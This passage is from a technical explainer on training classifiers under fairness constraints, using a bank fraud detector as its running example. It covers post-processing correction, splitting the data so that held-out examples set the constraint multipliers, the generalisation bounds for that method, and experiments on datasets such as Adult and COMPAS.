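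*FaiREE* (2022) extends the ranking idea for choosing cut-offs to fairness constraints. For demographic parity, the method sorts the held-out scores within each group and lists the pairs of ranks, one per group, for which the probability of too large a disparity is at most δ. It then picks the pair with the lowest estimated error.

### A good fair classifier that correction misses

Correction can only use the trained model's output, and Woodworth and colleagues constructed an example in which that output contains nothing useful. In the bank example, suppose half of all applications are fraudulent, 99% of frauds come from group B, and 99% of honest applications come from group A. A check of the applicant's payslips is right 98% of the time, and its mistakes don't depend on the applicant's group.

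A classifier that uses only the payslips has an error rate of 2%, and its false positive and false negative rates are the same in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Ordinary training doesn't find it. When the payslips and the group suggest different predictions, the one based on the group is correct about twice as often, so the most accurate classifier ignores the payslips and flags everyone in group B. Its error rate is 1%, but its false positive rate is 0% in group A and 100% in group B.

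The correction can use only the classifier's decision and the person's group, which here carry the same information. To equalise the error rates, it has to flag the same share of each group at random. The corrected classifier is then wrong half the time.

Part of the problem is that the classifier returned decisions rather than probabilities. The true probability of fraud is about 67% for someone in group B with clean payslips and 33% for someone in group A with suspicious ones. If the classifier had returned these probabilities, the bank could have set a cut-off above 67% for group B and below 33% for group A. The corrected classifier would then flag exactly the people with suspicious payslips, as we would expect from Hardt and colleagues' theorem.

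But Woodworth and colleagues show that scores don't help if the class of models is too restricted to represent those probabilities. Among linear models that use only one feature, the one with the lowest squared error uses the group, so its scores again contain no information about the payslips. Correction then gives everyone a score of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, although a model that used the payslips would have an error of about 0.02. Such limits are common because developers restrict models to prevent overfitting.

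### Constraining first and correcting afterwards

Woodworth and colleagues' answer is to apply the constraint during training as well, so that the correction has little left to do. Their procedure splits the data into two parts, for simplicity of equal size:

1. On the first part, train a classifier under the constraint, as in their one-sample procedure.
2. On the second part, choose the settings of Hardt and colleagues' correction that give the fewest errors while keeping the difference between groups below a tolerance.

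In the example above, training under the constraint would rule out the classifier that flags everyone in group B and select the one that uses the payslips. This makes correction safe. A lemma in the paper shows that if a classifier's error rates differ between groups by at most α, correction can remove the difference while raising the overall error rate by at most α. The proof gives both groups the higher of the two false positive rates and the lower of the two recalls. Neither group's rates move by more than α, so the overall error rate can't rise by more than α.

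The detector with recalls of 80% and 70% has an α of 10 points, so correcting it can add at most 10 points to its error rate. The actual increase is smaller. If 2% of applications in group A are fraudulent, the error rate rises by about 4 points in group A and stays the same in group B. For the classifier that flagged everyone in group B, α is 100 points, so the lemma gives no useful bound.

The main theorem combines the two steps. If the class of models contains a classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final classifier satisfies

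error rate ≤ best fair error rate + C₁ × √((VC + log(1/δ)) / (n × P))

population difference ≤ C₂ × √(log(1/δ) / (n × P))

As before, VC is the VC dimension, P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and label, and C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants. When the classifier was trained under the constraint on a single sample, the bound on the difference between groups included the VC dimension. Here that bound does not include it, because the second step searches only over the correction's settings.

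Capacity still affects the error rate, although the constraint stays under control. After the first step, a high-capacity model may have a large difference between groups in the population, and the bank's classifier makes more mistakes once that difference is removed. This is why the bound on the error rate includes P, while the bound for training on one sample did not.

To keep the extra error below ε and the difference below α, the theorem asks for a sample size of the order of

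(VC/ε² + 1/α²) / P

If ε and α are both 5 percentage points and the rarest combination makes up 1% of the population, then, ignoring constants, meeting the constraint requires about 40,000 cases regardless of the model. Accuracy requires about 840,000 cases for a linear detector with a VC dimension of 21, and 40 million for a class with a VC dimension of 1,000. Checking whether a fixed classifier satisfies the constraint already takes on the order of 40,000 cases, so no procedure could meet the constraint with far fewer.

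The first step is impractical as written because minimising a count of errors under such a constraint takes too long for almost any useful class of models. Woodworth and colleagues prove, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a closely related problem for linear classifiers takes exponential time in the worst case. Developers therefore have to use an approximate method of constrained training for the first step, and the theorem for the two-step method doesn't cover the result exactly. The second step takes little computation and needs only decisions, groups and true outcomes, so the bank can repeat it as new outcomes come in without retraining the detector.

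### Tests on real data

Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, compared the two-step procedure with its first step alone on the Adult data. They used logistic regression with gender as the group, and trained under the constraint with an approximate algorithm from Fairlearn. The gender labels contained deliberate random errors to protect privacy. The first step alone used the whole training set, while the two-step procedure used half of it for each step. Over ten random divisions into training and test data, the two-step classifier had the smaller difference between groups at every level of privacy. It was also less accurate, though its accuracy improved as the random errors became rarer. The experiment agrees with the theory, but the noisy labels make it an unusual case because correction also has to make up for the noise's effect on the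 constraint in training.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) reports a much larger comparison, which found little benefit from constraining the training at all. Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, five of them from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They used four ordinary learning methods, alone and combined with five fairness methods that alter either the data or the training. In the main experiments, the constraint was equalized odds across the four largest racial groups.

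Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to correction in two ways. First, researchers usually made correction equalise the rates exactly but compared it with methods that left some difference, which is easier. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote correction as a linear program that allows any chosen difference. Second, a fairness method could look better only because it started from a better model. To address this, they reset each constrained model's cut-offs for each group to maximise accuracy alone, which they call unprocessing. This shows how accurate the model's scores would be without the constraint.

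On each dataset, they trained models on 60% of the records and held out 20%. On the held-out set, they picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and fitted corrections to it for a range of allowed differences. On the remaining 20%, the corrected versions of that model matched or beat all the other models at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. On three of the five census datasets, the model they picked came from a fairness method combined with gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees). Those methods had evidently produced good scores, but correction was still at least as good a way to enforce the constraint. Correction was also fast, whereas one of the better training-time methods took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

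Cruz and Hardt accept Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples as valid but conclude that they don't arise in these datasets. They suggest that gradient boosting gives scores close to the true probabilities on tabular data, as Hardt and colleagues' theorem requires. They didn't test images or text. An image classifier that has memorised the few blond men in its training data may rank new ones badly, and no choice of cut-offs can repair that. The datasets were also large, from 49,000 to 2.3 million records, so they could set a few cut-offs accurately on the held-out data. A correction based on the 42 Black high earners in the held-out part of Adult would be mostly noise.

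### Using people's groups at prediction time

Hardt and colleagues' correction treats two people with the same score differently if they belong to different groups, so the bank has to know each new applicant's group, which is often impossible. Mozannar and colleagues point out that US credit card companies may not ask applicants about their race, yet have to prove that their decisions don't discriminate. If the bank never knows the group of new applicants, it can't apply the second step of the two-step procedure.

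One workaround is to guess the group, for instance race from a person's surname and address, but such guesses can bias the measured differences. Mozannar and colleagues instead let each applicant report a group that is sometimes wrong, with a known probability. With two groups and a moderate privacy setting, 73% of reports might be true. Equalising the rates between the reported groups doesn't guarantee equal rates between the real ones, so their method first uses the known error probability to estimate the real groups' rates. This requires more data, and applicants still have to answer a question about their group.

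A single cut-off for everyone avoids the need to know which group each new person belongs to, but it can't equalise two groups' error rates. A constraint applied during training requires group membership only for past cases. Held-out data can help with this approach too, including with constraints for which no simple correction exists.

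## Setting the constraint penalties on held-out data during training

A simple correction works when adjusting a few numbers is enough to meet the constraint. In the business listings task, the limits covered recall in 16 countries, and it isn't obvious which few numbers a developer could adjust afterwards to meet them all. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers*, Cotter and colleagues therefore apply the idea behind the two-step procedure to the multipliers. During training, the fitting player chooses the parameters using the training set, while the multiplier player sets the penalties based on violations measured on the held-out set. This method works for any constraint on an average over the data.

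### Multipliers as hyperparameters

A hyperparameter is a setting that the training algorithm doesn't fit, such as the strength of weight decay. Developers usually train a model with each of several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. A bank could choose its multiplier the same way, by training a detector for each of ten values and keeping the most accurate one that flags at most 10% of held-out honest applicants.

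Trying every combination of ten penalty values for each of ten constraints would require ten billion training runs. The search can also miss the useful values, as the 20 fixed weights did in Ramirez and colleagues' experiment. The two-player method instead adjusts all the multipliers at once in response to the measured violations.

Setting the multipliers on a separate dataset helps because the held-out data then influence the model only through the multipliers, and there is just one multiplier per constraint, while a network may have millions of parameters. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that multipliers can overfit to the held-out data, as any hyperparameter can, but they expect a smaller constraint gap than when the parameters and multipliers depend on the same examples.

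### What each player optimises

The players have separate objectives. The fitting player chooses θ to minimise

average over the training set of [λ₁ ℓ₀(x; θ) + λ₂ ℓ̃₁(x; θ) + … + λₘ₊₁ ℓ̃ₘ(x; θ)]

and the multiplier player chooses the weights to maximise

average over the held-out set of [λ₂ ℓ₁(x; θ) + … + λₘ₊₁ ℓₘ(x; θ)]

As before, ℓ₀ is the ordinary loss and ℓ₁ to ℓₘ are the constraint losses. The tilde marks a surrogate, which must never be lower than the constraint loss it replaces. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The ordinary loss now has its own weight, λ₁, whereas the Lagrangian method fixed that weight at 1. Only the ratios between the weights matter to the fitting player, so with one constraint, λ₁ = 0.4 and λ₂ = 0.6 have the same effect as an ordinary multiplier of 1.5.

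In the one-dataset Lagrangian game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Using separate datasets makes the game non-zero-sum, so both players can gain from the same change. Suppose the detector flags no honest applicants in the training set but 13% in the held-out set, and for simplicity both players count actual flags. If λ₂ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the multiplier player's score improves by 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012, and the fitting player's penalty term also improves, falling by 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

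This makes the theory harder, because finding a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, is PPAD-complete for non-zero-sum games. That means computer scientists know no efficient general method. Cotter and colleagues had already met this problem in *Two-Player Games*, where the players had different losses because only one used surrogates. They looked for a weaker kind of equilibrium there, and they do the same when the players have different datasets.

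### Swap regret and the weight on the loss

A player's regret is how much better it would have done over the whole run by following some alternative rule. External regret compares its choices with the best fixed set of weights. Swap regret compares them with the best rule of the form "whenever you put weight on this item, put it on that item instead". The fitting player only needs low external regret, but the multiplier player needs low swap regret.

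One particular swap shows why. Suppose the bank's multiplier player had moved all the weight on the loss to the constraint. In each round, this would have added λ₁ × (held-out violation) to its score. If its swap regret is at most ε per round, the average of these products is at most ε. Dividing by the average of λ₁, written λ̄₁, gives

held-out violation of the mixture ≤ ε / λ̄₁

where the mixture uses each round's model with a probability proportional to that round's λ₁.

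For example, suppose three rounds have λ₁ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their models flag 18%, 12% and 9% of held-out honest applicants. An equal mixture would flag 13%. The mixture weighted by λ₁ flags (0.2 × 18% + 0.5 × 12% + 0.8 × 9%) / 1.5 = 11.2%, which exceeds the 10% limit by 1.2 percentage points, or 0.012. The swap would have gained 0.006 per round on average, and dividing that by the average λ₁ of 0.5 gives the same 0.012.

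This argument uses only held-out measurements. A proof based on external regret would also have to use the fitting player's results on the training set, so the bound on the violation would again depend on the model's capacity.

The weight λ₁ also indicates whether training is succeeding. It falls towards 0 when a constraint is violated, because that constraint gains weight, and rises towards 1 when the model is feasible, meaning that it meets every constraint. Cotter and colleagues describe λ₁ as the multiplier player's "belief" that the model is feasible. If the held-out violation stays at 0.03 in every round, λ̄₁ can be at most ε / 0.03, so it must shrink as ε does.

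### One round for the fraud detector

The practical algorithm keeps a square table with a row and a column for the loss and for each constraint. The bank's table has two rows and two columns. Each column is a rule for redistributing the weight on one item, and the current weights are the ones that the table as a whole leaves unchanged. With a step size of 10, the first round could go like this:

1. All four entries start at 0.5, so λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.5.
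2. The fitting player draws a small batch of training applications and takes one gradient step to reduce 0.5 × loss + 0.5 × surrogate violation.
3. The multiplier player draws a batch of held-out applications and counts flags, using the parameters from before that step. The detector flags 18% of the honest applicants, so the violation is +0.08.
4. The multiplier player multiplies both entries in the constraint's row by exp(10 × 0.08 × 0.5) = 1.49, which gives 0.746.
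5. It rescales each column to add up to 1. The loss row now contains 0.40 and the constraint row 0.60, so the new weights are λ₁ = 0.40 and λ₂ = 0.60.

The equivalent ordinary multiplier has risen from 1 to about 1.5, so the next gradient step will penalise false alarms more heavily. If the detector flags 13% in the next round, λ₁ falls to 0.36. If it then flags 9%, λ₁ rises to 0.38. From the second round on, the two columns differ because step 4 uses each column's own weight in the exponent. The algorithm therefore runs one copy of a simpler update method for each item, which keeps swap regret low.

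A developer may not need the swap-regret update. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter and colleagues compared it with a simpler update that controls only external regret, using the same data for both players. The simpler update usually had slightly lower test violations and slightly higher test error. The swap-regret update was clearly better on only one of seven tasks, the one involving search queries that call for a map, and they found no experimental evidence that its extra complexity was worthwhile.

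*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers* also includes a version close to the ordinary Lagrangian method. It fixes the weight on the loss at 1 and keeps the usual update rule, so a developer who already trains with multipliers only has to change which data the program uses to count violations. Cotter and colleagues include this version in their experiments but prove nothing about it.

### Choosing the final mixture

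Training produces a long sequence of models, most of them poor. Cotter and colleagues save 100 at regular intervals and then run a "shrinking" step. For each saved model, it measures the loss on the training set and the violations on the held-out set. A linear program then finds the probabilities that minimise the average loss while keeping every average violation at or below a tolerance. Suppose the bank has saved four detectors:

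| Detector | Training loss | Held-out honest applicants flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.050 | 14% |
| Q | 0.068 | 11% |
| R | 0.074 | 9% |
| S | 0.100 | 4% |

The best mixture that flags at most 10% uses R with probability 0.8 and P with probability 0.2, for an average loss of 0.069. An equal mixture of Q and R, the detectors closest to the limit, has a higher loss of 0.071.

The tolerance is the smallest non-negative value that some mixture can achieve. If it is zero and the limit restricts accuracy, the mixture will be exactly at the limit on the held-out data, so a bank that wants to be confident of staying below 10% in the population needs to set a stricter limit on that data.

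### Why the held-out averages remain reliable

How much stricter the constraint must be during training depends on how much its value on the held-out data can differ from its value on new data. A bound for a single classifier fixed in advance doesn't apply to this difference, because the multipliers respond to the held-out data and so the models depend on those data too. The proof of Cotter and colleagues' Theorem 1 handles this dependence by restricting the multipliers used to train the models to a finite grid of values.

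The weights can take infinitely many values, but the algorithm in the theorem rounds them to the nearest point on a fine grid before fitting a model. The fitting player then passes the rounded weights to an oracle, an idealised optimiser that returns a model whose objective is within ρ of the lowest possible. The oracle uses only the training set and always returns the same model for the same weights. Each grid point therefore gives exactly one model, and the training set determines the full list of models before anyone looks at the held-out data.

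The held-out data affect which models on the list the algorithm visits, but they can't add a model to it. The earlier bound for a fixed list of candidate detectors therefore applies, extended to cover every constraint as well as every model. The bound also covers any mixture of models on the list, because the mixture's rate is an average of their rates. Only the proof uses the full list, so nobody has to compute it.

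A grid that is fine enough needs at most (10B/ε)ᵐ points, where B is the largest size that the loss or a surrogate can have. Multiplying by the number of constraints and taking logarithms gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of held-out data, for every model on the list and every constraint,

|population average − held-out average| < range × √((m × log(10B/ε) + log(2m/δ)) / (2n))

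where n is the number of held-out examples and "range" is the distance between the highest and lowest values of a constraint loss. The fraud detector's constraint loss runs from −0.1 to 0.9, so its range is 1. With one constraint, B = 1, 5,000 held-out examples, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the numerator is log 1,000 + log 40, or 6.9 + 3.7. The bound is

√(10.6 / 10,000) = 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. For a single detector fixed in advance, the same calculation gives 1.9 points, so freedom to choose the multiplier adds 1.4. Hinge losses can be larger than 1, but B is inside a logarithm, and raising it to 10 only increases the bound to 3.6 points. To use the bound as a safety margin, the bank would train to a held-out limit of about 6.7%.

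The number of constraints matters much more:

| Constraints | 5,000 held-out examples | 50,000 held-out examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 26.4 points | 8.4 points |

The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of constraints, because each constraint adds a dimension to the grid. With ten constraints, the list can contain 10³⁰ models. One way to limit the number of free multipliers is to compute them with a small model that takes a description of each constraint as input. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work that does this, and notes that when the small model is too simple, training enforces averages of the constraints instead of each one individually.

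Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem of small groups. The bank's loss is an average over all applications, nearly all of them honest, so an error of 3.3 points in the average means an error of about the same size in the false positive rate. But if frauds from group B make up 0.2% of applications, 5,000 held-out applications contain only about ten of them. With n = 10, the same formula allows an error of 73 points in the recall for group B.

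### What the split improves and what it costs

For comparison, Cotter and colleagues prove a guarantee for the ordinary Lagrangian game on one dataset. Let G_train be the largest difference between training and population averages over every model in the class, and G_held the corresponding difference on held-out data for the models that the algorithm visits. Apart from constants, and provided that some model meets the constraints with enough room to spare, the limits are:

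| | Violation in the population | Extra loss compared with the best compliant model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One dataset | ε + G_train | ε + G_train |
| Two datasets | ε + G_held | ε + G_train + G_held |

With two datasets, the model's capacity no longer affects the bound on the constraint violation, but it still affects the bound on the loss. Splitting the data also leaves each player with less of it, so G_train is larger than it would be if the fitting player used all the data. The guarantee compares the loss with that of the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints. This is an easier standard than the best model that satisfies the original constraints, because surrogates overestimate the violation and so exclude some models that comply.

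Suppose the bank has 10,000 applications and trains a network with a million 16-bit parameters. If both players use all the data, the finite-list bound on the gap is more than 2,000 percentage points, which is meaningless. Splitting the data in half lowers the bound to 3.3 points. But if there are only 200 possible detectors, the bound is 2.1 points without a split and about 3 with one. A simple model with many constraints may do better without a split, because the multipliers can be more flexible than the model.

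The benefit also disappears if the developer fits the network's parameters to the held-out data. Cherepanova and colleagues tried applying fairness penalties to a held-out set of chest X-rays. According to *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), they first trained the network without a constraint and then fine-tuned all of it on the held-out set. On their small test set, the average difference in AUC between men and women was between 0.054 and 0.091, no better than without a penalty. The grid argument doesn't apply here because all the network's parameters could adapt to the held-out images.

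### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The oracle is the most obviously unrealistic assumption, because no known method reliably finds a nearly optimal neural network for any given weights. But the held-out averages can be reliable even if the oracle's models are poor, provided the models depend only on the rounded weights and the training set. A poor optimiser meets this condition if it always starts from the same parameters and uses the same random numbers.

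The practical algorithm takes one gradient step from the previous round's parameters, so the current model depends on the whole history of multipliers, and through them on many separate held-out measurements. Two runs with the same current multipliers can have different models if their earlier multipliers differed. Cotter and colleagues therefore present this algorithm as a heuristic.

Their Theorem 2 replaces the oracle with ordinary gradient descent, restarted from zero in every round. It assumes that the loss and the surrogates are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at least as sharply as a fixed bowl. Each choice of weights then has exactly one best model, and a small change in the weights moves that model only a little. Every model the algorithm fits is therefore close to one from the grid, so the algorithm itself no longer needs to round. The theorem covers linear models with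 a suitable penalty on large parameters, but not neural networks.

Theorem 2's guarantee for held-out averages also requires the original constraint losses to change smoothly with the parameters, so, like Barthakur and Chamon's guarantee, it doesn't cover the false positive rate itself. It is also looser than Theorem 1's. With 5,000 held-out examples, one constraint, and values of 1 for the theorem's measures of curvature, smoothness and size, the bound is more than 9 points.

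The theorems also assume that some model satisfies the constraints by a margin γ. They state this for the true constraints, but the proof uses the surrogates, which is a stricter requirement. For a 10% limit on false alarms, a detector that scores every applicant far enough below the flagging threshold has a γ of about 0.10. If the bank also requires high recall, γ depends on how well any model in the class can separate frauds from honest applicants, which the bank doesn't know. Rahimi and colleagues argue that guarantees based on such a margin always depend on the population, even when a paper presents them as general.

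Finally, the training data have to generalise well enough. Theorem 1 gives a lower limit for the average weight on the loss:

λ̄₁ ≥ (γ − ρ − 2ε − 2 × G_train − G_held) / (γ + range of the loss)

With γ = 0.10, a perfect oracle, ε = 0.01 and G_held = 0.033, this is positive only if G_train is below about 2.4 points. That condition is hard for a high-capacity network to meet, although such networks are the main reason for splitting the data. Even if G_train is zero and the loss has a range of 1, the formula guarantees only that λ̄₁ is at least 0.043, so the term ε / λ̄₁ in the limit on the violation could be as large as 23 points.

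A smaller ε would help, but the required number of rounds grows with 1/ε². For one constraint and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 55,000 rounds. The grid has only 1,000 points, so the bank could reuse models and would need at most 1,000 training runs. In practice, developers can check λ̄₁ after training. If it is 0.5, ε / λ̄₁ is 2 points, and the limit on the population violation is 5.3 points.

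### Reliable measurements of a constraint that is still violated

The assumptions about γ and G_train concern whether training can bring the held-out violation close to zero. Cotter and colleagues point out that the population violation stays close to the held-out violation whether or not these assumptions hold. A bank can therefore accurately estimate a violation that its training method cannot remove.

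This can happen when a network fits its training data perfectly. Suppose both the loss and the surrogate are hinges, and the network scores every honest applicant in the training set below −1 and every fraud above 1. Both hinges are then zero on every training example, so no network can do better, whatever the weights. The oracle may return this network for all 1,000 grid points. If it flags 13% of held-out honest applicants, the multiplier player raises λ₂ round after round, but the network stays the same. The held-out measurement is still reliable, since the list contains only one model. This agrees with Theorem 1, because G_train is at least 13 points and the lower limit on λ̄₁ is negative.

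A higher cut-off would fix this detector because it acts directly on new applicants' scores, whereas a multiplier can change the model only through its effect on the training loss.

Other losses never quite reach zero. The logistic loss keeps falling as scores become more extreme, so a multiplier always has some effect on the gradients. For the fraud detector, the effect is to weight one class more heavily. If the surrogate has the same form as the loss, the fitting player weights each fraud by about λ₁ and each honest applicant by about λ₁ + λ₂. With λ₁ = 0.4 and λ₂ = 0.6, honest applicants count 2.5 times as much. Research on weighted losses in deep networks is therefore relevant, even though most of it isn't about constraints.

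### Evidence from reweighted networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the training data there was no clear relationship. They then took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, and on average 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a given test image. Runs with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights made no more difference than changing the starting point.

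Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple explanation of why the effect of weights fades in linear models. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. When a linear model can separate the classes, training with the logistic loss eventually leads to the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. Extra copies don't change where the examples are, so this boundary stays the same. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, develop a formal theory of this fading effect and extend it to weights that are optimised during training.

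Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study training weights that change from round to round, as multipliers do. One of their examples is Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has a high loss, much as a multiplier player would. For linear models with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss, they prove that the final model doesn't depend on the weights. Each gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one set of parameters that such steps can reach from a given start fits every example, so the weights can affect only the path training takes to it. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks.

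The proof that training reaches this perfect fit requires every weight to settle above zero. In the two-dataset game, a persistent violation drives λ₁ towards zero, which also drives the weight on frauds towards zero, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The multiplier might regain its influence, but the fitting player would then gain little by continuing to catch fraud.

The results also depend on very long training. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune such a model for three or four passes. In the image experiments, penalising large parameter values restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for wide networks,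 such a penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. This is consistent with the CelebA experiments in which flooding and early stopping helped MinDiff.

Wang and colleagues argue that the cause is the shape of the loss, not perfect fitting as such. The tail of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the score grows, so multiplying an example's weight by 4 can shift the balance between two examples by only log 4, about 1.4 units of score. That shift becomes negligible as scores grow into the hundreds. They propose a loss whose tail shrinks more slowly, such as 1/z, where z is the score in the direction of the correct class. With this loss, an example with 4 times the weight ends up about twice as far from the boundary as its counterpart, however large the scores become.

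In their theoretical setting, one class has far more training examples than the other, but the test set is balanced. The widest-margin boundary has a test error of at least one in eight. With the new loss, the error goes to zero as the sample grows if the weight on the smaller class is about the cube of the imbalance ratio, or 1,000 for a ratio of ten to one. In neural network experiments on datasets including CelebA, the reweighted new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, by up to 9 percentage points in test accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose their weights from the known imbalance in the data, so these experiments don't show whether a multiplier player that responds to held-out violations would find weights that work as well.

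## Experiments comparing one dataset with two

A developer with a fixed number of labelled examples can let both players use all of them or reserve some for the multiplier player. Cotter and colleagues compared these options on simulated data and four real datasets, giving each player half of the examples when they split the data. The model trained without a split therefore fit its parameters to twice as much data. If it had used only the training half, splitting would have looked better than it is.

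The experiments compared using one dataset with using two, both for the swap-regret algorithm and for the version close to ordinary Lagrangian training. All runs used the optimiser's default settings, so neither option benefited from extra tuning.

### Simulated data

For the simulation, they drew 1,000 points in a plane from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The classifier had to tell which cloud a point came from, with a recall of at least 97%. To make overfitting easy, they replaced each point's two coordinates with 1,000 features. They drew another 1,000 reference points from the same clouds and calculated the closeness of each point z to each reference point w as

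exp(−‖z − w‖² / 2σ²)

where σ controls how quickly closeness falls with distance. At a distance of 0.5, it is 0.88 if σ is 1 but only about 0.000004 if σ is 0.1. With a small σ, only the nearest reference points matter, so a classifier can learn a separate answer for each tiny neighbourhood.

Each of the ten runs randomly split the points into equal training, held-out and test sets. The one-dataset model fitted its parameters to about 667 points and the two-dataset model to about 333, so even a linear model had more parameters than examples. The other models were networks with one hidden layer of 5, 10 or 100 units, and the largest had about 100,000 parameters.

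The models overfitted more as σ fell. Splitting the data brought test recall consistently closer to the required 97% but slightly reduced accuracy. The benefit was smallest for the linear model and largest for the network with 100 hidden units, which agrees with the theoretical bounds. But if half the points in a test set are positive, each missed positive lowers recall by 0.6 percentage points. There were also only ten runs, so the trend across model sizes is more reliable than any single difference.

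### Four real datasets

| Dataset | Constraints | Model | Training examples | Test examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities and Crime (is a community's crime rate in the top 30%?) | False positive rate in each of eight groups of communities no higher than the overall rate | Linear | 1,459 | 499 |
| Business listings (do two describe the same business?) | Recall of at least 95% in each of 16 countries, for chains and for other businesses; accuracy for other businesses at most 10 points above that for chains | Lattice (an interpolated look-up table) | 11,560 | 3,856 |
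| Adult (does a person earn over $50,000?) | Positive rate for each of four groups at least 80% of the overall rate | Network | 32,561 | 16,281 |
| COMPAS (will a person reoffend?) | Recall for each of four groups at most 5 points above overall recall | Network | 4,110 | 2,026 |

The two networks each have one hidden layer of 50 units, more than the tasks need. Cotter and colleagues chose these networks because they overfit, so the two tasks favour splitting. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the training examples. The test examples stayed the same, so averaging reduces the effect of chance in the splits but not in the choice of test examples.

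In the next table, "violation" means the largest constraint violation on the test data. The constraint gap is this violation minus the largest violation on the data used to set the multipliers. That data is the whole training set when the method uses one dataset, and the held-out half when it uses two.

| Dataset and algorithm | Test error, one dataset | Test error, two | Violation, one | Violation, two | Gap, one | Gap, two |
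| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities, swap-regret | 17.3% | 19.9% | +0.022 | −0.008 | +0.022 | −0.008 |
| Communities, Lagrangian | 18.1% | 19.5% | +0.001 | −0.012 | +0.002 | −0.012 |
| Business listings, swap-regret | 22.2% | 22.1% | +0.073 | +0.072 | +0.047 | +0.032 |
| Business listings, Lagrangian | 23.2% | 26.7% | +0.042 | +0.041 | +0.042 | +0.038 |
| Adult, swap-regret | 15.6% | 16.9% | +0.011 | +0.005 | +0.011 | +0.005 |
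| Adult, Lagrangian | 15.6% | 16.5% | +0.013 | +0.008 | +0.013 | +0.008 |
| COMPAS, swap-regret | 35.3% | 37.8% | +0.038 | +0.004 | +0.043 | +0.007 |
| COMPAS, Lagrangian | 34.9% | 37.8% | +0.029 | +0.006 | +0.034 | +0.009 |

Splitting the data helped most clearly on COMPAS, where it removed about nine tenths of the violation with the swap-regret algorithm and four fifths with the Lagrangian one. A network trained without the constraint had a violation of 0.004 on its training data but 0.046 on the test data. With one dataset, the multiplier player therefore had almost nothing to correct, and adding the constraint reduced the test violation only to 0.038. With held-out data, it could measure the disparity that the network would have on new cases.

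On Adult, splitting roughly halved the violation, from 0.011 to 0.005, but the violation was small even without it. If a network predicts a high income for 20% of people overall, the constraint requires a rate of at least 16% in each group. With a violation of 0.011, the worst-off group's rate is 14.9%, and with 0.005 it is 15.5%.

On the Communities dataset, the choice of algorithm mattered about as much as splitting. Switching from the swap-regret algorithm to the Lagrangian one, without splitting, reduced the violation from 0.022 to 0.001 and raised the error by 0.8 points. Splitting with the swap-regret algorithm raised the error by 2.6 points.

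The negative violations on Communities are puzzling. The eight groups form four pairs, such as communities with a low and a high share of Asian residents, and each pair covers every community. The overall false positive rate is an average of the pair's two rates, so they can't both be below it, and the largest violation can't be negative. The constraints probably allowed some slack that the paper doesn't mention.

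### Why the business listings did not improve

With the swap-regret algorithm, splitting reduced the constraint gap on the business listings by about a third, from 0.047 to 0.032. But the violation on the data used to set the multipliers rose from 0.026 to 0.040, which offset nearly all of the improvement. The Lagrangian algorithm did worse, because its violation hardly changed while its error rose by 3.5 points.

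One likely reason is that the lattice model barely overfits. Without constraints, its error was 14.8% on the training data and 15.6% on the test data. Splitting helps when a flexible model has adapted to its training examples, and this model had done so only slightly.

Another likely reason is that some countries have few true matches. The held-out half contains 5,780 pairs of listings, or about 360 per country on average, and only true matches count towards recall. If recall is low in a country with few matches, the multiplier player raises that country's penalty. The fitting player then puts more weight on the few matches from that country in its own half, but there may be too few for the model to learn anything that works on other listings.

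Noise in the test set also raises the largest violation. If the true recall were exactly 95% in all 16 countries and the test set had 100 matches from each, the lowest measured recall would be about 4 points below the limit on average. Much of the remaining violation could therefore come from measurement noise, which no training method can change.

### The price of splitting

Splitting the data increased the test error in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Part of the increase may come from actually meeting the constraint, and the rest comes from fitting the model to half as much data.

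On COMPAS, having fewer examples to fit seems to explain much of the increase in test error after splitting. With the swap-regret algorithm, splitting lowered the training error from 21.6% to 15.4% but raised the test error from 35.3% to 37.8%. The network has about 1,700 parameters, and after the split it had only 2,055 examples to fit, so it could memorise a larger share of them. A one-dataset run on a random half of the data would have helped to separate the effect of having less data from the effect of using two datasets, but Cotter and colleagues report no such run.

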